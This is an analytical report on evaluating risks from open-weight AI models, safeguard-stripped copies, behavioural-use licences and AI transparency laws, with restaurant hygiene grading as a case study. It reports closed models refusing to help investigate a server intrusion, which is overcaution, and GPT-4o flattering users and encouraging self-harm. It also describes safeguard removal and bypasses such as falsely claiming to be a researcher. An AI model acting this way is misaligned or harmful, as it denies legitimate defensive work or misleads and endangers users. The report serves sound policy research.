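When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do that, because other people have copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month from the model-sharing website Hugging Face.

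Published weights stay in circulation, which also limits how anyone can evaluate the decision to publish them. Hua could compare programmers' work with and without Fable 5 because the model became unavailable and later returned. A developer that publishes weights can't make that kind of comparison, so it has to rely mainly on estimates made before release. After publishing, it can still try to limit what people do with the model through a licence that forbids certain uses.

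### Six questions about an open model

In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a framework for judging the marginal risk of open-weight models, meaning the risk they add beyond existing models and tools. It amounts to six questions, shown here for a hypothetical open-weight model that clones voices:

1. What is the threat? Criminals might phone pensioners in a grandchild's voice and ask for money.
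2. How common is the harm already? Criminals may make such calls with commercial cloning services, or without AI.
3. What defences exist? Banks may delay unusual payments.
4. What does the open model add? A study needs evidence that criminals succeed more often with it than with the tools they already have.
5. How hard is it to defend against the added risk? Families could agree on a password.
6. What does the answer assume, and how uncertain is it? It may assume that criminals can run the model without expert help.

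Kapoor and colleagues judged that the research available in 2024 was not enough to establish the marginal risk of open models. Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still do not compare these models systematically with existing tools.

The answer to the fourth question depends heavily on the comparison. Suppose that testers ask novices to attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, with these results:

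| What the novices use | Successes per 100 |
|---|---|
| Internet only | 20 |
| Best closed model, with its safeguards | 22 |
| Best model already downloadable, safeguards removed | 25 |
| New open model, as released | 21 |
| New open model, safeguards removed | 27 |

A developer that compares its model as released with the internet would report 1 extra success, while a critic who compares the modified version with the internet would report 7. The marginal risk is 2, the difference between the modified new model and a modified version of the one already available, because attackers can modify both. The best closed model would be the wrong baseline even if it were far more capable, because its safeguards limit what an attacker gets from it.

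To fill in the last row, testers have to build the modified version themselves before release. Tse and colleagues recommend this and describe research that adapted open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse and compared them with other open and closed models. Such tests estimate the worst case better than tests of the released version do, but a skilled attacker may still find improvements the testers missed.

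A developer can also learn from a staged release. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI, whose staff co-wrote their framework, first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then offered it more widely through its own service, and finally published the weights. While people use the model through the service, the developer can count dangerous requests. The count may be too low because an attacker who knows the weights are coming can wait for a copy that nobody monitors.

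### What officials and researchers have concluded

In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the US government's telecommunications agency, reviewed whether to restrict open model weights. It concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, as Toh and Jain (2026) report in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. The agency also recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the models and respond as they became more capable.

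Two years later, Bengio and colleagues call the problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench ineffective rules if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. According to Tse and colleagues, the same international report accepts that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk, but warns that small risks from successive releases can accumulate.

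Recent proposals favour deciding case by case. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) would let developers publish more capable models only after showing that the models are safe. Toh and Jain would keep the weights of the most capable models private and let a regulator decide who may use them. Their main evidence is that people can cheaply remove a model's safeguards, so a safety test of the original is weak evidence about modified copies. This is a good reason not to rely on the safeguards, but it does not show how much harm the modified copies cause.

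Tse and colleagues would set the level of scrutiny by comparing a new open model with the best closed ones. A model far less capable than those would need only a simplified evaluation. But the best closed models keep improving, so a model that would have received the strictest review one year may get a light one two years later, although it is no less dangerous. The lighter review makes sense only if attackers can already get similar help elsewhere, which the developers of the best closed models try to prevent.

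### Why the counterfactual moves

Once people can download one capable model, withholding a similar one changes little. Suppose two developers are about to publish equivalent models, and either would raise novices' success rate from 20 to 26 in 100. If one developer holds back, the rate still reaches 26. Each can therefore truthfully report that its own release adds nothing, even though the two releases together raise the rate by 6 in 100.

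The right counterfactual therefore depends on who is deciding. A single developer should ask what happens if it alone withholds its weights. A government considering a rule for every developer should ask what happens if they all do, allowing for developers abroad whom the rule does not bind. A study of one release can make such a rule look useless even when it would prevent most of the harm.

Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose a developer may publish any model that adds no more than 1 success per 100 to what people can already download. Eight releases that each add 1 would raise the rate from 20 to 28 per 100, and the rule would allow all of them. Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend. One way to do this is to also compare each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the best model available two years earlier.

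The fixed baseline shows how much the danger has risen, but not how much of that rise a rule could have prevented. Some of the rise would have happened anyway if developers not covered by the rule were making the same progress.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open models limits how long a restriction on a closed model can be useful. If withholding a model prevents 6 attacks a year, and a comparable open model appears after four months, the restriction prevents about 2 attacks.

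Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Casper and colleagues cite 2024 and 2025 estimates of 6 to 12 months. Both ranges are old for such a fast-moving field.

A more recent test covered Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which offered it through its service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary by Adam Hadley, director of the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, reports on a joint evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. On a 32-step simulated cyberattack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. This suggests a clear gap in offensive cyber work and gives reason to doubt that the Chinese models of mid-June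 had already caught up with Mythos Preview.

To convert the gap of 11.5 steps into a length of time, an evaluator would find the date when a closed model first averaged 17 steps on the same test. If that was in February, Kimi K3 was about five months behind when it appeared in July. The lag would probably differ for biology or persuasion. The evaluators also tested the model as Moonshot served it. A modified copy might do better, or it might do worse, since Hadley notes that removing safeguards can damage a model's performance.

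Attackers also need hardware that can run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. Hadley points out that this protection ends when somebody with enough hardware offers a modified version as an online service. The useful lag therefore lasts until ordinary criminals can get access. That may happen well after publication for a large model and almost immediately for a small one.

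### Copies without safeguards

Several people have tried to count the modified copies that anyone can download. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, reports the number of Hugging Face models labelled "abliterated", a common term for modified copies. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used machine learning to identify such copies from their links to other models and to harmful training data. The largest count appears in CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, which covers an October 2026 report by Tech Against Terrorism.

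| Date | What was counted | Number | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Models labelled "abliterated" | about 600 | WYSU |
| August 2025 | Uncensored models found by machine learning | over 11,000 | *Consiglieres in the Shadow* |
| May 2026 | Models labelled "abliterated" | over 6,000 | WYSU |
| September 2026 | Repositories advertised as uncensored or without safeguards | over 29,000 | CBS News |

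Only the two WYSU figures count the same thing, and they show a tenfold rise. The others use different definitions, so the rise from 11,000 to 29,000 may partly reflect a wider search. A repository is a project folder, and several can hold the same model in different formats. All these figures measure supply rather than misuse. Some copies may not work as advertised, and many may have almost no users.

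Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) describes the first edition of its benchmark, from July, which put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models. Graders judged that about a third of the responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search could find. Two models without safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that for the larger October edition, the group tested 162 models with 627 questions and ranked 134 of the models. According to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026), 81 models gave at least one complete answer, 51 others gave useful advice, and two provisionally passed. All 13 models without safeguards failed. CBS News reports that one of Meta's small Llama models scored about 97 out of 100 in its original form and about 3 after modification.

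The headline failure rate of three in five may be less alarming than it sounds, because a single complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject was enough to fail a model, even if it refused the other 626 of the 627 requests. The scores are more informative. Apart from the modified copies, open and closed models scored about the same, which suggests that the danger specific to open weights comes from modification.

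But the safeguards on ordinary models were also easy to bypass. Users who said they were terrorists got a usable response just under 2% of the time, while users who said they were safety researchers got one 16.9% of the time, and an attacker can falsely make the same claim. The weaker these safeguards are, the less an attacker gains from a copy without any, and the lower that copy's marginal risk.

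According to CBS News, the group cautions that the benchmark measures whether a model provides what someone asked for, not whether a person could act on it. The scores are therefore only a proxy for the capability to do harm. In the Active Site trial, AI help did not clearly improve novices' ability to complete the core laboratory tasks.

### What little known misuse proves

Tech Against Terrorism found almost no use of open-weight models by extremists. The one exception was a chatbot. According to LBC, a self-described Nazi removed a model's safeguards, gave it a persona and sold access to it. The finding is more credible because it runs against the interests of Tech Against Terrorism, which campaigns for limits on modified copies and asks governments and developers to fund independent benchmarks.

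In July the group counted more than 30 public cases in which an AI tool had assisted in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths, although the attackers might have been able to act without AI. The group's announcement doesn't separate cases involving hosted chatbots from those involving modified copies.

A search that finds no extremist use of modified models is stronger evidence that such use is rare if the search was likely to detect it. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that such use is common or rare. If a search would detect common use 90% of the time, finding nothing should lower the official's probability that it is common from 50% to about 9%. If the search would detect it only 30% of the time, the probability should fall to about 41%.

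Investigators probably detect the misuse of open models poorly. A company that hosts a chatbot can keep a record of conversations and give it to the police, but a model on a laptop leaves evidence only on the laptop. Suppose that 20 plotters use hosted chatbots and 20 use modified models at home, and investigators identify the tool in 15 of the first group and 1 of the second. The public record would then show 15 cases involving hosted chatbots and 1 involving a modified model, although equal numbers of plotters used each.

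Hadley adds that arrests are a lagging indicator, reflecting conduct from months or years earlier, and that arrest data cover only the cases that led to charges. Özcan and colleagues similarly argue that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety. This goes a little too far. If capable modified models have been easy to get for a long time and no catastrophe has followed, that is some evidence that these models do not make catastrophic misuse easy, though it is much weaker evidence about models released last month.

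Researchers also disagree about why extremists would use these models. Sceptics cited by Hadley argue that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Hadley accepts most of this but thinks it makes modified models more worrying, because they are becoming that kind of tool and nobody can monitor them. Hadley's view, unlike the sceptics' view, implies that the share of known plots involving modified models should rise as the models get easier to run. Researchers could see this trend only if investigators recorded which model each plotter used.

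Other criminals already use open models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* cites earlier research showing that cybercriminals increasingly run their services on uncensored language models. Terrorism may differ because an abusive image is itself the harm, while a plan for an attack is only a first step. Low use by extremists is therefore a poor guide to misuse in general. On the present evidence, a government could reasonably treat image models more strictly than text models.

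### Limiting the spread of modified copies

The National reports that Tech Against Terrorism wants websites to keep modified copies of open-weight models out of their search results, recommendations and app stores if the copies fail an independent test, and to give those copies only to people with a verified identity. These restrictions would apply to the modified copies, not the original models, and the group does not ask for an end to open-weight releases.

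Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that some of the group's recommendations were incompatible with open research and could make the wider ecosystem less safe. He gave the example of OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face's servers. Advanced closed models refused to help investigate because they mistook the work for an attack, so the company used Chinese open-weight models instead. The example supports the value of open weights, and perhaps of weaker refusals, but it does not show that defenders need copies with every safeguard removed.

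A website could test the search restriction before applying it everywhere. It could pair modified copies with similar download numbers, remove one of each pair at random from search and recommendations, and compare downloads for six months. The evaluator would also have to track downloads of other versions of the same model, on that website and elsewhere, because users may take a different copy. Even a fall in total downloads would only be a proxy for a fall in harm, since the few people determined to do harm are the most likely to keep looking.

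### Behavioural-use licences

Common open-source licences such as MIT and Apache mainly govern copying and redistribution and, unlike behavioural-use licences, do not forbid particular applications. A behavioural-use licence prevents misuse only if its terms apply to whoever ends up with the model, the owner finds out about a breach and can act on it, and the threat of action deters someone who would otherwise have caused harm.

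Daniel McDuff and colleagues counted roughly 40,000 software and model repositories that used such licences by the end of 2023, including those for well-known models such as BLOOM, Llama 2 and Stable Diffusion. The count measures how widely developers have adopted the licences but doesn't measure how users behave.

Licence terms often disappear when people reuse a model. In their 2025 audit *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, James Jewitt and colleagues traced licences from models on Hugging Face to applications on GitHub. A permissive licence had replaced restrictive terms in about 35% of the model-to-application links. If the terms disappeared at the same rate in each of three successive reuses, about 27% of the final products would still carry them (0.65³). Dropping the terms does not cancel the original owner's rights, but later users may never learn that the terms exist.

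Finding breaches is also difficult, because the owner of an open-weight model cannot see how people use it. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, whose licence barred military use of its models. Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. The case came to light without any monitoring under the licence, and a user who kept quiet about a breach would probably never be discovered.

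Even a discovered breach may not lead to a successful lawsuit. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that copyright protects model weights, because US copyright requires a human author and a training program calculates the weights. Without copyright, the owner would have to rely mostly on contract law. A contract generally binds only people who accepted its terms, and someone who got a copy from a third party may not have done so. Henderson and Lemley noted that developers had suspended some accounts but had not gone to court to enforce such terms.

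A copyright owner can normally ask an American website to take down an infringing copy, but if this argument is right and the weights have no copyright, the request has little force. The website can still remove the copy under its own rules, as Hugging Face says it does when content breaks its policy.

Licences could still deter some users. A large company has lawyers who read the terms and a reputation to lose, so a ban on using a model for covert surveillance, for example, might stop it from selling surveillance tools built on that model. A criminal has little reason to worry about breaching a contract. If licences reduce harm, the effect should therefore appear mainly in the conduct of identifiable businesses, and a study of terrorists or fraudsters would be unlikely to find it.

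### Testing whether licences reduce misuse

Counting adopted licences, tracing lost licence terms and analysing enforceability do not measure misuse. A study that compared misuse under different licences would have to deal with selection bias, because developers who choose strict terms may also differ in their safeguards or in how much misuse their models attract.

A change of licence would give a better comparison. Suppose one developer drops its list of forbidden uses when it publishes a new version, and others of similar size keep theirs. An evaluator could count the products on sale that put each version to a use on the old list, such as covert surveillance, and compare the change with the change for the other developers. Uses that neither the old nor the new licence forbids would provide a placebo test. The evaluator would also need some model families that moved from permissive to restrictive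 terms, since a developer that relaxes its licence may be relaxing its other precautions at the same time.

Another possible test is to count how often researchers at military institutes name each model in their papers and patents. If licence bans on military use have any effect, these researchers should name models with a ban less often than equally capable models without one. The count would miss secret work, and a ban might only persuade researchers to stop naming a model they still use.

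Testing whether the terms can be made to last would be much easier. A website could remind a random half of the people uploading modified models to keep the original licence. If 65% normally keep the terms and the reminder raised this to 75%, about 330 uploads in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Keeping the terms would still be several steps away from reducing harm, but if people drop them when they reuse a model, there is little reason to expect the later steps to work.

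## Restaurant hygiene grades and transparency laws for AI developers

A disclosure rule binds the developer rather than the user, as a behavioural-use licence does. Supporters of disclosure rules expect developers to become more careful because customers, investors or officials will react to what developers publish. For years their favourite evidence was a Los Angeles rule requiring restaurants to post hygiene grades, which seemed to have cut serious food poisoning by a fifth. Researchers with more data later traced most of that fall to the end of an outbreak caused by contaminated eggs.

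### Grades in the window

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county government voted to make restaurants display their latest hygiene inspection result as a letter grade, with an A for scores of 90 or more. The rule took effect on 16 January 1998, but restaurants in the county's cities did not have to display their grades unless their city required it.

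In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie found that inspection scores rose and that restaurants with an A took in about 5% more revenue than those with a B. But an unusual number of scores landed at the cutoff for an A, which suggested that inspectors had become more lenient. They therefore turned to hospital admissions, which inspectors could not influence.

In 1998, hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Los Angeles admissions for other digestive illnesses, which hygiene grades should not affect, rose by 2.9%. Using data from 1995 to 1999, Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory grades reduced food-related admissions by about 20%.

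Nearly 30 jurisdictions have adopted restaurant grading since the illness finding, according to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019). Officials or commentators cited the finding in 61% of the debates identified in the paper. New York City budgeted $3.2 million for its scheme.

### How an outbreak became an effect

Ho and colleagues had accepted the finding too. They were planning a randomised trial of grades in Seattle when they noticed that hospital admissions varied so much from year to year that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect. They then collected hospital records from 1983 to 2009 and salmonella reports going back to 1964 to find out why Los Angeles had been different.

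The longer records showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state just before Jin and Leslie's data began. The main source appeared to be a single large egg ranch. Northern California saw no overall increase. Producers then tightened their safety procedures, and illness fell across the south. An invented example shows how such an outbreak can make a useless rule look effective:

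1. Salmonella normally makes 12 people per 100,000 ill each year in both the north and the south of a state. An outbreak raises the southern rate to 26.
2. A study's data begin the following year, after the peak. The southern rate is 22, then 20, then 18, and the average of 20 looks like the normal level.
3. A southern city adopts a rule at the start of the fourth year, when the outbreak is nearly over. Its rate is 14 that year and 12 the next, an average of 13.
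4. The north, which serves as the comparison group, stays at 12 throughout, so subtracting its change removes nothing.
5. The study credits the rule with a fall of 7 cases per 100,000, or 35%, although the rule did nothing.

A comparison group from southern California would have had the same outbreak and recovery. Orange County, next to Los Angeles, did not grade its restaurants. The table gives Ho and colleagues' figures for salmonella cases per 100,000 people.

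| Year | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Between 1995–1997 and 1998–1999, the average rate fell by 7.6 cases per 100,000 in Los Angeles and by 10.8 in Orange County. The more likely explanation for the gap is that the outbreak ended a little faster in Orange County, although difference-in-differences would imply that grades caused 3.2 extra cases per 100,000.

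Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test. They applied Jin and Leslie's method to the rest of Southern California as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, though none had. The estimated reductions were about 24 to 27%, the same as in their replication for Los Angeles.

### A missing term in the equation

The original analysis had a second flaw. Jin and Leslie used other digestive illnesses as an additional comparison group. The full version of this approach, called triple differences, takes the difference-in-differences estimate for food-related illness and subtracts the corresponding estimate for illnesses the rule should not affect. But their equation allowed the two kinds of illness to follow separate trends only in Los Angeles and assumed a shared trend everywhere else.

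In Southern California outside Los Angeles, food-related admissions fell by about 17% while other digestive admissions rose by about 9%. When the equation uses a single trend for both, each appears to fall by about 5%. Los Angeles had almost the same actual changes, but compared with this artificial average it seems to have reduced food-related illness by a further 24%. When the equation allows the two types of admission to have separate trends in both places, the effect disappears.

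Neither flaw alone explains the whole result. When Ho and colleagues corrected the equation but kept the rest of California as the comparison group, the estimated cut in admissions from compulsory grades shrank from 27% to 18%. When they also switched the comparison group to Southern California, the estimate fell to zero. Its 95% interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from an 18% fall to a 22% rise. The data count against the famous 20% fall but do not rule out a smaller benefit.

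In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by the decline relative to central and northern California but agreed that there was no significant decline relative to the rest of the south. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019), two of the critics answered, more convincingly, that the fall began well before 1998 and covered ten counties, some more than 100 miles away. Los Angeles had over 20,000 restaurants to inspect, so any influence on its neighbours should have built up slowly, but the supposed effect appeared at full size across the south in the first quarter of 1998. Such spillovers would also undermine the original study, which relied on nearby places being unaffected.

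### A randomised test of grades

The Seattle trial eventually went ahead. *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design* (Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias, 2020) describes how Seattle and the surrounding King County introduced grades in 2017. Politicians wanted the whole county covered that year, so no area could be left out permanently. The researchers therefore divided the county into four regions with similar histories of illness and randomised the order in which the regions started.

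The King County trial found no appreciable effect on illness, hospital admissions or food handling. A separate team of inspectors measured food handling, and because they issued no grades, they had no reason to be lenient. The official inspectors may have become less willing to record serious violations for the same conduct, as Jin and Leslie had suspected in Los Angeles. People did seem to report more suspected food poisoning. The trial doesn't prove that grades never work, because it included only four regions and King County's grades summarise several inspections, whereas Los Angeles used one.

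The trial also guarded against the common error of crediting a safety rule with an improvement that would have happened anyway. Governments often adopt such rules because something has just gone wrong. Large outbreaks in 2015 had increased the pressure for grades in Seattle, and illness would probably have fallen afterwards without them. Evaluations of AI laws that follow a widely reported incident will have the same problem.

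One observational study still suggests that grading reduces illness. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports that salmonella infections in the city fell by 5.3% a year, relative to the rest of the state, in the five years after grading began, which would add up to about 24%. The result compares one city with a region that may have a different food supply, so it needs the same check for earlier outbreaks, and the randomised trial deserves more weight.

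### Report cards for heart surgery

Disclosure can also change behaviour for the worse. In December 1990 New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery, and it later named individual surgeons. Pennsylvania did the same from November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon usually knows more about a patient than the adjustment can capture.

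Report cards on death rates give surgeons a reason to avoid risky patients. Suppose a hospital operates on 80 healthier patients, of whom 2% die, and 20 sicker ones, of whom 10% die. Its death rate is 3.6%. If it replaces ten of the sicker patients with healthier ones, the rate falls to 2.8%, though no operation has become safer. In a survey of cardiac surgeons, 63% said that the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

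Earlier studies had found that deaths after bypass surgery fell in New York, but they counted only patients who had the operation. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) followed elderly heart attack patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994, whether or not they had surgery. Hospitals have little chance to select these patients because a heart attack is an emergency. The researchers compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania with that in other states.

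Relative to other states, bypass patients in the two states became healthier, with 4 to 5% less hospital use in the year before their operation, but heart attack patients in general did not. The number of bypass operations rose only among healthier patients. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis and did not change significantly in the other.

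The report cards had benefits too. Sicker patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, as one would hope if the cards steer people towards better care. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that the cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Only two states adopted the cards, so some other local change could explain part of the result, though it held up when they compared those states only with neighbouring ones.

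An AI developer could respond in the same way to a rule requiring it to publish safety results. It could skip the tests it expects to do badly on, or classify an incident as just below the reporting threshold. An evaluator who saw only the published results would mistake this for an improvement in safety. The remedy, which Dranove and colleagues used, is to measure a group that the company cannot select.

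### What the AI laws require

The main transparency laws for AI developers took effect, or will, on different dates.

| Law | Main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Publish a summary of training data and keep technical documentation for regulators. Developers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission from 2 August 2026 |
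| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with a shorter general deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents | 1 January 2027 |

A safety framework is a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. SB 53 imposes its full duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Illinois's SB 315 is a similar state measure.

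The laws protect trade secrets. Under SB 53, a developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. In the EU, most of the risk documentation goes to regulators, who must keep it confidential.

These exemptions are reasonable, because a full account of a model's safeguards could help someone defeat them. But the exemptions limit what outsiders can evaluate. If a published framework contains little about testing for cyberattacks, a reader may not know whether the developer does little testing or has removed the details. A regulator could read the full and published versions of each framework and report what share of each subject's material the developer withheld, without revealing the contents.

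### Why the staggered dates are not an experiment

Comparing places where laws start at different times works better for restaurant hygiene grades than for AI transparency laws. A restaurant in Orange County is not subject to Los Angeles rules, so Orange County can serve as a comparison group for Los Angeles. Most AI developers covered by one transparency law are covered by the others, and they sell the same models everywhere, so one place is a poor comparison group for another.

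Suppose SB 53 led developers to repair a weakness in their models, and the repair reduced fraud by 20% in every American state. A comparison of California with Texas would find no effect, because Texas would have received the same repaired models. New York would seem to gain nothing in 2027 for the same reason. Jin and Leslie proposed this kind of spillover for restaurants in Southern California, where it was unlikely, but it is almost certain for software sold worldwide.

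Developers also prepare in advance. California's governor signed SB 53 three months before it took effect in January 2026, and some companies had published safety frameworks voluntarily since 2023. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, before SB 53 applied to any of them. Comparing the months just before and just after January 2026 would miss much of the change, including anything companies did because they expected some kind of law.

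Too few developers have revenue near the $500 million threshold to compare those just above it with those just below. A company may also cross the threshold in the same year that its models become more capable and attract more misuse. The EU gives models released before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply, but comparing them with newer models would confuse the effect of the rules with progress in the technology.

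### What researchers have measured so far

Most of the evidence is about whether developers do what a rule says, which is the first step by which a rule could reduce harm. Anyone can easily see whether a company has posted a framework on its website, but checking that the company follows it requires access to internal records.

In 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A low score shows that a company has promised little or described its promises vaguely. It doesn't show that the company's models are dangerous, and the company could raise it by rewriting the document.

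The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and use. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The 2025 average is not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because that edition introduced new indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. If ten companies average 58 and five new ones average 25, the overall average drops to 47 without any company disclosing less. To measure change over time, an evaluator should recalculate the scores for the same companies on the same indicators.

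All three editions of the index came out before SB 53 took effect, so they could serve as a baseline. But the index measures disclosure, which the laws directly require, so higher scores after 2026 would not be enough to show that the laws made AI safer. Inspection scores also rose in Los Angeles, and researchers needed hospital records to check whether people were healthier. No published study appears to have measured whether any of these laws changed how developers build or test models, or reduced harm.

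Restaurant grades were also easy to act on, because a customer could see a B in the window and eat elsewhere. Few people will read a long safety framework before choosing a chatbot, so if these laws work, it will probably be because regulators, journalists, investors or a company's own staff hold the company to what it published. An evaluator could look for evidence of this, such as releases that a developer delayed because its framework required it.

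### An outcome to compare

A better outcome to measure would be the share of reported bypasses (ways around a model's safeguards) that still work 30 days after the developer learns of them. Independent testers would find bypasses for each major model every quarter, report them privately, and retest them 30 days later. This would measure a hazard, and a developer could not improve its result by writing a better framework or choosing which tests to publish.

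The comparison should be within each company. SB 53 is about catastrophic risks, so testers could sort the bypasses into those that unlock help with cyberattacks or weapons, using harmless stand-ins for the weapons questions, and those that unlock something outside the law's scope, such as harassing messages. The second group would serve as the control, as other digestive illnesses did in the restaurant studies. If disclosure makes developers more careful about catastrophic risks, the share of bypasses left open should fall faster in the first group. Both groups come from the same companies on the same dates, so the comparison works even though the companies sell worldwide.

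Suppose 40% of bypasses normally still work after 30 days, and a law reduces this to 30% for the subjects it covers. To detect that change with 80% power, testers would need about 730 bypasses on covered subjects and 730 on other subjects before the law, and as many again after it. With 12 developers and 20 bypasses of each kind per developer every quarter, this would take a little over nine months before the law and the same after it. In practice it would take longer, because bypasses of the same model resemble one another.

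The testing would have to start well before a law is passed, so it is too late for SB 53. Nine months of earlier data would not be enough to show whether the starting level was normal, but two or three years would. If someone published a powerful new bypass technique shortly before a law took effect, the share of open bypasses would jump and then fall as developers caught up, much as salmonella did. Testers should also watch whether the harassment bypasses stay open longer after the law, because a developer might speed up repairs on the subjects it has to report by moving staff from the others.

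## Counting AI incidents and scoring model safety

Nobody yet tracks the share of known bypasses that still work after 30 days. For now, an evaluator who wants to know whether a rule has made AI safer can use either counts of incidents in which AI caused harm or scores of how models respond to dangerous requests. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists evaluating safety measures as one use of incident reports. But the number of incidents counted can rise while harm falls, and test scores can improve without any change in harm.

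### How the AI Incident Database counts

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, held more than 750 incidents when Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed it in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). People submit news articles and other documents, and editors decide whether each describes a new incident or one already on file.

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. The editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They do not judge whether every allegation is true.

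A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. The database can include a case where a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a fraudster using a cloned voice, but it usually excludes one where a robot detects its own fault and shuts down. It therefore leaves out most cases where a built-in safeguard worked, and cannot be used to measure how often one was needed.

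Editors add later articles about an event to its existing record, so a widely covered event still counts once. But they may record a campaign of attacks as one incident and also create separate records for notable attacks within it. The total depends partly on these choices, and the editors clarified the rules for making them in October 2026.

### How the OECD counts

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and mostly automatic monitor. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes these steps:

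1. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an event.
2. Language models sort the events that involve AI into incidents, which caused harm, hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm, and unrelated events.
3. The models classify each article separately, and the most common answer decides the event's label.
4. Another model compares the event with the ten most similar ones on file and merges any that match.

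The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A story that stays in the news for months may therefore count more than once.

The OECD's description puts the daily total of incidents and hazards at about 10 in one place and about 30 in another. Over a year, that is roughly 3,700 or 11,000, a gap larger than the effect of almost any rule. The OECD also changed its method in November 2024 and is still relabelling older cases. Until it finishes, a comparison across that date may reflect the new method as much as any change in harm.

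### Why the count can rise while harm falls

A rising incident count can mean that AI is doing more harm, that more people are using it, that journalists are more interested, or that a law now requires companies to report incidents. The table shows an invented country where a reporting law works.

| | Year before the law | Year after the law |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 1,000 | 800 |
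| Share that reached the database | 10% | 25% |
| Incidents in the database | 100 | 200 |

The law reduced incidents by a fifth, but the number recorded in the database doubled because companies reported a larger share of them. An official who looked only at the database would conclude that the law had failed.

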